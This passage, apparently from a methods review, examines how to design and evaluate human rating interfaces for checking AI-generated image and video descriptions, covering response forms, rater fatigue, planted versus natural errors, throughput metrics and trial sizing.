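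The form also changed what people flagged. People left 26.2% of sentences untouched when marking errors but only 0.3% when correcting them, and they changed more than twice as many words as they marked. Some of the extra changes reworded translations that were already good. The marking form gave people no way to flag missing words or wrong word order. An interface for image claims could discourage needless rewording by accepting corrections only to factual details such as numbers, colours or objects.

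People who changed more did not necessarily catch every error. Kreutzer and colleagues found mistakes in meaning that remained in the corrected sentences, especially where the sentence read smoothly and something else more obviously needed fixing. In one case the software had turned the program name "cadnano" into "Caboano", and the wrong name was left in. Similarly, a rater who is busy fixing a clumsy sentence about the awning might overlook a false detail in it.

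Raters also take longer when they have to give more information about each error. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) compared two ways of marking errors in translated paragraphs. The typical rater took 34 seconds per paragraph with the simpler one and 49 seconds with MQM, a more detailed scheme that includes the type of each error. Raters for VisionHall and HalDec-Bench also label error types, which is worthwhile only if someone will use the labels.

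Corrections take extra time only when the rater finds something wrong, so they take less time overall as models improve. If each correction added 42 seconds, correcting the 266 wrong sentences in every 1,000 from ShareGPT would take about three hours, while correcting the 65 in every 1,000 from GPT-5 would take about 45 minutes. Changing £2 to £3 should also be quicker than repairing a translation. The main risk is that a rater who has to type something every time she objects will start to accept doubtful claims. A team could avoid this by having the first rater give only verdicts and a second write the corrections, which would also check the first rater's objections.

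### Four forms for checking video descriptions

In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) tested all four forms on a task much closer to claim checking. Participants watched short video clips, each with a description such as "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor", and said whether the description was correct. Half of the descriptions were correct, 25% had one error, 15% had two, and 10% were completely wrong. Each participant used one form throughout and had 30 minutes to check up to 100 clips.

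The researchers recruited 149 people, who took part for extra credit, and removed 13 whose average quality score was below 60%. Of the remaining 136, 31 answered by marking incorrect words, 35 by choosing yes or no, 35 by correcting words and 35 by writing free text.

To calculate the quality score, the researchers divided each description into components, usually a subject, an action, an object and a place. The score is

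Q = (components the participant handled correctly) / (all components in the description),

where handling a component correctly means keeping it if it is right and correcting or removing it if it is wrong. Yes/no answers simply scored 1 or 0.

Shahriari and colleagues adjusted response times for the length of the clip and the number of components, so the results show which forms were faster but not how many seconds each clip took. They split the trials into four periods of 25 to measure change over time. The table gives differences as Cohen's d, in standard deviations. The analysis used ranks instead of raw scores, so these values can't be converted into seconds or points.

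| Comparison | Response time | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Free text against yes/no | Slower (4.79) | Higher (0.83) |
| Free text against marking | Slower (3.29) | Higher (0.79) |
| Free text against correcting | No significant difference | Higher (0.59) |
| Correcting against yes/no | Slower (4.69) | No significant difference |
| Correcting against marking | Slower (3.19) | No significant difference |
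| Marking against yes/no | Slower (1.49) | No significant difference |
| Second period against first | Faster (2.24) | No significant difference |
| Fourth period against first | Faster (2.99) | Lower (1.12) |

Quality held up for the first three periods and fell in the last. Free text fell furthest (d = 2.03 between the first and last periods). It started with the highest score of the four response forms and ended below marking and correcting. People writing free text also sped up in the last period, when they were faster than those correcting words (d = 0.62).

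### How far the quality score can be trusted

The same mistake gets a different score depending on the response form. Suppose the clip shows someone putting towels on the floor, not clothes, and the participant doesn't notice. He scores 0 with the yes/no form but 0.75 with any other form, where he gets credit for correctly leaving the other three components alone. The yes/no scores therefore vary more and can't be compared directly with the rest.

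Participants who corrected words or wrote free text could also earn points for adding accurate details, which could take their score above 1. The paper's text describes these extra points, but the printed formula omits them. Someone who missed the towels but added that the floor was wooden could still score 1. The steep fall in free-text quality might therefore mean that people stopped adding details, even if they caught as many errors as before.

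Shahriari and colleagues left correct descriptions out of their main analysis because they wanted to study active feedback, so the analysis can't show how often people objected to a correct description. They found the same overall trends when they repeated the analysis with correct descriptions included, but a combined score still doesn't separate hits from false alarms.

The 60% cut-off has a similar problem. A participant who accepted every description without watching the clips would average 50% with the yes/no form and about 76% with the other forms, assuming four components per description. If the researchers applied the cut-off to all trials, as their diagram suggests, it would have removed careless participants from the yes/no group but kept equally careless ones in the other groups.

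Response times probably fell more because of practice than fatigue. Most of the speed-up came between the first and second periods, while quality stayed the same. Raters in *Error Span Annotation* also got faster, by about 0.17 seconds with each paragraph under the simpler scheme. In the last period of free text, speed rose but quality fell, which looks more like a loss of effort.

Time pressure could also explain that loss of effort. Participants had half an hour for 100 clips, or 18 seconds per clip, and those using the slowest forms were most likely to run short of time and hurry. The degrees of freedom in the analysis also imply that about 30 of the 544 combinations of participant and period had no data, perhaps because some people never reached the last clips. Repeating the experiment without a deadline, and reporting hit and false alarm rates separately, would show whether free text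 is more tiring.

### What the feedback is worth in training

Shahriari and colleagues then fine-tuned two open video models on each kind of feedback to predict whether a description matched its clip.

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes/no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words corrected | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

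The order suggests that richer feedback is more useful, but the test set had only ten clips, so each clip accounts for ten percentage points. For both models, the gap between free text and correction was less than ten points.

The set-up also made the task unusually easy, because the prompt included the rater's feedback. For example, a model might read that a person carries bags of books up the stairs, and that a user had answered "no" when asked if this was correct. It could then judge whether the description was accurate without using the video. The accuracies therefore measure how well the models used a comment about the same clip, which is of little use to a developer who wants a model that can check new videos without such feedback.

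The researchers also had a language model, Llama 3, turn the simpler feedback into full sentences. This raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82% with corrections, but lowered it from 65% to 26% with yes/no answers, because Llama 3 had to invent what was wrong. A team that wants explanations should collect at least the corrected word from the rater.

Cen and colleagues ran a much larger test. Their annotators write a critique of a model's video description, and the model then rewrites the description. The researchers damaged accurate critiques in one of three ways and trained a model on each version. They then measured how often each model preferred the corrected description to the original.

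| Critiques used in training | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Accurate and complete, with fixes | 89.8% |
| Errors pointed out, but no fixes | 67.2% |
| One correction missing | 56.6% |
| One correction replaced by a false one, or a false one added | 47.1% |

The fixes clearly helped here, but missing and false corrections did more harm than leaving the fixes out. Real raters make mistakes in only some of their critiques, so they should do less harm in practice. Even so, a team should prefer reliable yes/no verdicts to detailed corrections that raters get wrong.

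Annotators using this method spent about 15 minutes on each video, the same as untrained workers who wrote descriptions from scratch. The annotators' descriptions were far more accurate and much longer, at 405 words instead of 110. But the annotators were also experts with one and a half to three months of paid training, so the method explains only part of the improvement. They spent a third of their time on spatial details, such as whether someone moved to their own left or to the left of the frame.

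### Accuracy over a long session

Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, began with wartime radar operators, who missed more aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Norman Mackworth later had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and their performance also dropped after half an hour. Claim checking differs from both tasks because the image stays on screen for as long as the rater wants.

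Results from people who checked images at their own pace are more encouraging. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed the work of thousands of online workers over several months. In one task, workers saw an image with a question and an answer, and judged whether the question was relevant and the answer right. With practice, the time per decision fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. Among workers who completed at least 100 batches of 50 decisions, agreement with the majority vote barely changed, from 88.1% at the start to 89.0% at the end.

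However, agreement with the majority is a weak measure of how many errors people catch. Workers judged about 88% of the answers correct, so someone who accepted every answer would have agreed with the majority about as often as the average worker did. The study also followed people over weeks or months, and those who felt tired could take a break or leave.

The same researchers had 1,134 workers judge short phrases about boxed parts of photographs, such as "the zebras have stripes", a task very close to claim checking with a region link. Accuracy on planted checks stayed steady in every group, averaging 93% to 95%. But the false phrases in these checks were obvious mismatches, such as "a very tall sailboat" for a woman in a white dress, so a tired rater could reject them and still miss a subtler error such as a wrong price.

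Mammogram reading provides better evidence about misses, because doctors later learn which patients had cancer. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used records from the normal work of 360 specialists, who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. About 1% of the women had cancer.

| | Start of session | 200th case without a break of at least 20 minutes |
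|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.66% | 3.24% |
| Mean time per case | 73.7 s | 55.1 s |

Most readers took more than two hours to read the 200 cases. As they went on, they worked faster and gave fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they found did not fall significantly. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain this as a shift in the readers' decision criterion, like the one that occurs when targets are rare.

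The data don't rule out a moderate fall in detection. When extended over 200 cases, the confidence interval runs from a drop of about 21% in the odds of detecting a cancer to a rise of 3%. The paper also discusses a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, in which cancers detected fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases.

Specialists looking for cancer also have a stronger reason to concentrate than raters paid per caption. The results should carry over best to photographs that raters check at their own pace. Video is more like radar, because something like a falling orange may be on screen for only half a second. A rater who plays a clip without pausing may therefore miss more as she tires, even if she doesn't with photographs.

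A team can check its own records for signs of inattention, such as long runs of the same label. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured these runs for three people judging the sentiment of texts. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9 over successive batches, and agreement fell most in the later ones. In claim checking, however, even a careful rater produces long runs. If 6.5% of sentences are wrong, she should accept about 14 in a row on average between errors. Missed planted errors would be a clearer sign of inattention, provided the planted errors are as subtle as the real ones and spread evenly over the session.

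### Breaks, session limits and other remedies

Official rules require breaks in some screening work, on the assumption that long sessions cause errors. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite requirements for a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening. In laboratory experiments, breaks have usually reduced the decline in vigilance, whether people chose them or the experimenter imposed them.

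Breaks led mammography readers to recall more women but did not reliably help them find more cancers. At the start of a session, readers recalled about 5% of women after at least eight hours away and slightly fewer after shorter breaks. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of seven readers, also found a higher recall rate in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten. If raters behave the same way, they will mark more claims as wrong after a break, and a team that counts only those marks could mistake the extra false alarms for better attention.

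The evidence for strict session limits is weaker. At one airport, screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes and could stop when they chose detected as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes, and they reported feeling more engaged. However, the study had only 22 screeners, and performance declined over time when images arrived at a high rate. These results suggest that lowering a quota such as DreamRealm's 500 samples an hour could help more than forcing everyone to stop after a set time.

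When two people check the same items, the second can work through them in reverse order so that they aren't both tired when they check the same item. A randomised trial in English breast screening, with more than a million women, tested this and found no effect on cancer detection. We would expect that result if readers weren't missing more cancers late in the session, so reversing the order might still help with a task where detection does fall.

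Stricter acceptance standards don't seem to make people work more carefully. Hata and colleagues told some workers that they had to get 96% of the planted checks right, and others that 70% was enough. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but 200 of the 267 workers who could see the stricter standard stopped once their score fell below it. Selecting good raters early is more practical. In their data on people who wrote questions and answers about images, a worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points.

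Short diversions and changes of task, such as switching from photographs to charts after half an hour, are also worth trying. A team could test whether they work by assigning the switch at random and comparing how many planted errors raters catch before and after it.

### Seconds, decline and felt workload

An interface can reduce the time per item, the loss of accuracy over a session or the effort people feel without reducing the other two. Several experiments have measured time. PageGuide's links saved about six seconds per task, the full-screen magnifier was faster than the lens or the fixed panel, and clerks entered data faster when the scanned field appeared beside the input box.

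Researchers have focused less on perceived workload. Students using the magnifiers gave the full-screen view the lowest workload score on the NASA-TLX, and Irons and colleagues collected workload ratings from people checking written answers with passages or explanations. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) repeats the common advice to eliminate scrolling because it tires people and wastes time, but gives no measurements.

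The PageGuide and HANSEL experiments can't show whether highlights still help after an hour, because each person checked only eight answers. Highlights might delay fatigue by reducing how much raters have to search, or raters might gradually stop looking outside them. The magnifier and data-entry results are averages, so they also don't show how zoom or layout affects accuracy late in a session.

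People's preferences are a poor substitute for measuring time and fatigue. In the translation experiment, people chose marking for 62% of the sentences where they had a choice, yet 60% of the participants said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, which was slower and lowered their hourly pay. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who read AI explanations found the task easy but missed most of the wrong answers. A useful trial of highlighting, zoom or layout would last as long as a normal shift, with errors planted throughout and raters asked about their workload before they leave.

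## Comparing interfaces: errors caught per hour and the size of trial needed

A screen that helps raters catch more errors may also slow them down, so a team choosing between two screens needs a measure that combines accuracy and time. One such measure is the number of errors a rater catches per hour:

errors caught per hour = 3600 × prevalence × hit rate / seconds per item

Suppose one claim in ten is wrong, and a rater catches 60% of the wrong claims at 30 seconds per claim. She checks 120 claims an hour, 12 of them wrong, and catches 7.2. If a new screen raises her hit rate to 70% but takes 33 seconds per claim, she catches 7.6 an hour, so the slower screen is better. At 37 seconds she catches only 6.8. The break-even point is 35 seconds, where her hit rate and her time per claim have both risen by one sixth.

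Errors caught per hour is a suitable measure for a team with more claims than it can check. It can mislead a team that has to check a fixed batch, because careless work scores well. A rater who spends ten seconds per claim and catches 30% of the errors finds 10.8 an hour but leaves most of the errors in the data. For a fixed batch, a better measure is the extra time per extra error caught. In a batch of 1,000 claims, the 37-second screen takes nearly two hours longer than the original and catches ten more errors, which is about 12 minutes per extra error. A second rater on the original screen would take about 21 minutes per extra error, even if her mistakes were independent of the first rater's.

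Neither calculation counts false alarms, and counting them can reverse the ranking. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested AI models that review hardware code. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 59% of the correct designs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% and rejected 1.8%. A measure of errors caught would put GPT-4.1 ahead, though its warnings would be nearly useless.

### One hundred answers with and without highlights

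The PageGuide experiment measured both accuracy and time as students checked AI answers with and without links to highlighted evidence. Suppose a rater with the students' average rates checks 100 answers, ten of them wrong.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 6 | 7 |
| Correct answers wrongly rejected | About 26 | About 13 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 19% | 36% |
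| Rating time | 122 minutes | 112 minutes |
| Errors caught per hour | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| False alarms per hour | 12.9 | 6.7 |

The saving of about nine minutes is based on the modelled difference of 5.6 seconds per answer. Nguyen and colleagues also report separate times for correct and wrong answers, which are less reliable. These imply a saving of about 16 minutes, because highlights cut the time for correct answers from 82 to 71 seconds but barely changed the time for wrong answers (76 and 77 seconds).

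The drop in false alarms may save more time than the faster rating. If a second person spends two minutes reviewing each rejected answer, the reviews take 64 minutes without highlights and 39 with them. The team then catches 1.9 errors per hour of combined working time without highlights and 2.8 with them.

### From half wrong to one in ten

This example assumes that the students' rates, measured when half of the answers were wrong, would hold when only a tenth are wrong. They probably wouldn't. In the search experiment that Kunar describes, the same drop in prevalence raised misses from 7% to 16%.

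Suppose the students became more reluctant to call an answer wrong, enough to produce that rise in misses, while their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same. Their hit rates would fall to about 41% without highlights and 52% with them, and their false alarm rates to 15% and 6%. Among the 100 answers, the rater would catch four errors and wrongly reject about 14 correct answers without highlights, and would catch five errors and wrongly reject about five correct answers with them.

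In this calculation, the highlights keep their advantage because the criterion shifts equally on both screens, but in practice it might shift further with highlights. If almost every highlight leads to a correct answer, raters may stop reading the evidence closely, much as people searched less thoroughly when they had reliable circles in Moher and colleagues' experiment. Testing this would require a trial at realistic prevalence.

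### Planted errors and natural errors

To measure a hit rate, a team must know which claims are wrong. The simplest way is to plant errors in descriptions that experts have already checked, such as by changing the price of the oranges from £3 to £2. The team then knows the type of every error and can plant enough of each type, such as miscounts or misread signs, to measure it separately. The team should edit the text rather than the image because, as *ZINA* points out, editing an image can introduce unintended changes elsewhere in it.

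*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) gives useful guidelines for planting errors. Writers answered questions about photographs and deliberately put one type of error in each answer, aiming for equal numbers of invented things, wrong descriptions, misread text and miscounts. They could place errors in the background or in remarks that had little to do with the question. The rest of the answer had to be coherent, and a reader had to be able to spot the error from the image without searching the web.

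Annotators agreed with each other more about these answers than about randomly chosen model outputs. This suggests that deliberate errors are clearer, though annotators can also agree because they all miss the same error. The annotators sometimes disagreed with the writers, so somebody should check each planted error before the trial.

AI detectors find planted errors easier to catch than natural ones. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark the wrong words in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro marked 66% of the planted wrong words but only 10% of the natural ones. A planted error is a small change to an otherwise accurate text, while a natural error comes from the same process as the words around it and often sounds plausible. The caption for one screenshot of a Mac desktop mentioned a Safari icon that wasn't there. Most models missed the error, probably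 because the icon usually is there. A rater might accept the dog under the market stall for the same reason.

Hardware code shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The 12 AI reviewers that Mahmud tested missed a combined 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs.

Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), programmers planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT and checked that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. People found these bugs harder to catch than the natural ones. But an earlier rater had already caught the natural bugs, so the comparison left out any that everyone had missed.

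Wang and colleagues made their planted errors harder in a similar way. One model wrote the errors, another tried to find them without seeing the image, and the researchers removed any that it found. After two rounds, a model not used in the filtering marked 47% of the wrong words, down from 71%. This filtering suits a trial of visual tools because it removes errors that a rater could catch from the text alone. However, the remaining planted errors were still much easier for the models to detect than the natural ones.

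A trial should therefore include natural errors as well, and report the two hit rates separately. To find them, experts have to check every claim in a random sample of outputs, with plenty of time and full control over the image. Using only errors that raters flagged in the past would leave out the ones people tend to miss. In the natural set built by Wang and colleagues, annotators corrected each caption and checked one another's work, and any batch below 97% accuracy went back for revision. Annotators earned 17 yuan for a caption with errors and 12 for a clean one, to encourage thorough checking, though this also rewards false alarms.

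Experts should recheck any item that nearly everyone gets wrong, because the answer key may be incorrect. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly faulty designs worked correctly, and that these six accounted for half of all the "missed" bugs.

### Laying out the trial

A team that wants to test highlights, automatic crops and an image that stays beside the text can build eight screens, one for each combination, so that each feature appears on half of them. Comparing the old screen with a new one that has all three wouldn't show which feature helped. With the eight screens, every judgement counts towards the estimate for each feature, so the trial needs no more judgements than a test of highlights alone. It needs about four times as many to show whether two features affect each other, for example whether highlights help less once the rater has a crop.

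The trial should include deliberately wrong highlights, about as often as the real software produces them. They should appear on both correct and wrong claims, so that the team can see whether a wrong highlight makes raters accept an error or reject a correct claim. The team needs to plan for enough of these cases. If a fifth of the highlights are wrong, only about 70 of 353 wrong claims will have a wrong highlight, and a hit rate measured on 70 claims is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

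To keep prevalence realistic, the team could follow Evans and colleagues, who slipped their test mammograms into a clinic's normal work, and add planted errors slowly enough that errors stay rare. Spreading the planted errors evenly over full shifts would show whether checkers catch fewer as they tire. The right prevalence depends on the images. In the captions Wang and colleagues collected, 26% of those for nature photographs contained an error, compared with 90% for film posters. The types of error also differed, with many misread words in charts and many wrong positions in film frames. If the team plants equal numbers of each type, it should weight the results by how often each type occurs naturally.

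### How many wrong answers a trial needs

The number of wrong items needed for each screen is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 60% to 70%, n is about 353. For a rise from 60% to 65%, it is nearly 1,500.

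Only wrong answers count towards the hit rate, so at 10% prevalence a trial with 353 wrong answers per screen needs about 3,530 answers per screen. Rating the answers for both screens would take about 140 hours at the speeds in the PageGuide experiment. A team could save time by comparing many designs at 50% prevalence, then testing the best one against the old screen at the realistic rate.

The formula also assumes that every judgement is independent. Twenty judgements by one careless rater tell the team less than one judgement from each of twenty raters. If each rater uses only one screen, the team should multiply n by

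1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of wrong items per rater and ρ measures how alike one rater's results are. With 20 wrong items each and a ρ of 0.05, the trial needs about 690 wrong items per screen instead of 353. If every rater uses both screens, differences in general ability largely cancel out and the increase is smaller.

The PageGuide experiment was too small to settle whether highlights help people catch errors. Its 92 students each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, which gives about 184 judgements of wrong answers per condition. If we treat these as independent, the experiment had about a 50% chance of detecting a ten-point gain in the share of errors caught. That share rose from 60% to 70%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of about zero to 20 points. The evidence for fewer false alarms is stronger, because accuracy on correct answers rose by 15 points, with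 an interval of roughly 7 to 23 points.

All the wrong answers in the Find tasks, where students checked an answer against one web page, also came from a set of only ten. If highlights happened to be very useful for two or three of them, the average gain would overstate the gain to expect on other pages.

### Mixed-effects logistic regression

The standard way to analyse such a trial is mixed-effects logistic regression. "Logistic" means that the model predicts the odds of a right verdict. Odds of 3 to 1 are the same as a 75% chance. "Mixed-effects" means that the model adjusts for each rater and each item as well as estimating the effects the team wants to measure, such as highlighting. It raises the predicted odds for a careful rater and lowers them for a difficult claim, so the team doesn't mistake the effect of good raters for the effect of a good screen.

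In symbols, with p as the chance of a right verdict,

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·H + c·W + d·H·W + rater + item.

H is 1 if the screen has highlights and 0 if it doesn't, and W is 1 if the claim is wrong and 0 if it's correct. The effect of highlights is b for correct claims and b + d for wrong ones. Without d, the model would estimate only a single average effect, so we could fail to notice if highlights helped raters with correct claims but made them miss errors.

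Nguyen and colleagues report one overall effect of highlights, 0.602 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a right verdict by about 1.8. That raises accuracy from 65% to 77%, the figure they observed. They report no separate test for wrong answers. Calculated from the raw percentages, highlights multiplied the odds of a right verdict by about 2.5 when the answer was correct and 1.6 when it was wrong.

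### Comparing several kinds of help

The rater-assistance experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) is a good model for testing several designs at once. People used web searches to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. One group worked without AI help, and nine others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident, and the AI's verdict was right for only 60.5% of them.

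| Help shown | Right verdicts overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. People shown the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed the verdict both when it was right and when it was wrong. The overall column doesn't show this harm, because their accuracy there was no worse than with no help. With only search results and quotations, people did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. A trial of highlights could likewise split its results by whether each highlight was in the right place.

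The advantage of quotations needs confirmation. It was the only significant overall improvement in nine comparisons with the unassisted group, and its p-value of .023 wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. Jain and colleagues also scored accuracy without separating hits from false alarms, so the results don't show whether people caught more false sentences or accepted more true ones. Their model for this comparison adjusted for differences between people but not between sentences.

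Every kind of help also made people slower. Quotations raised the share of correct verdicts by about 9%, so if they increased the time per verdict by more than that, they reduced the number of correct verdicts per hour.

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of raters, who were by then more practised. Accuracy without help on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The researchers ran a new unassisted group in each round; otherwise, they could have mistaken the effect of practice for an effect of the help. A team that tests highlights on new raters should repeat the comparison, with a new control group, once those raters have some experience.
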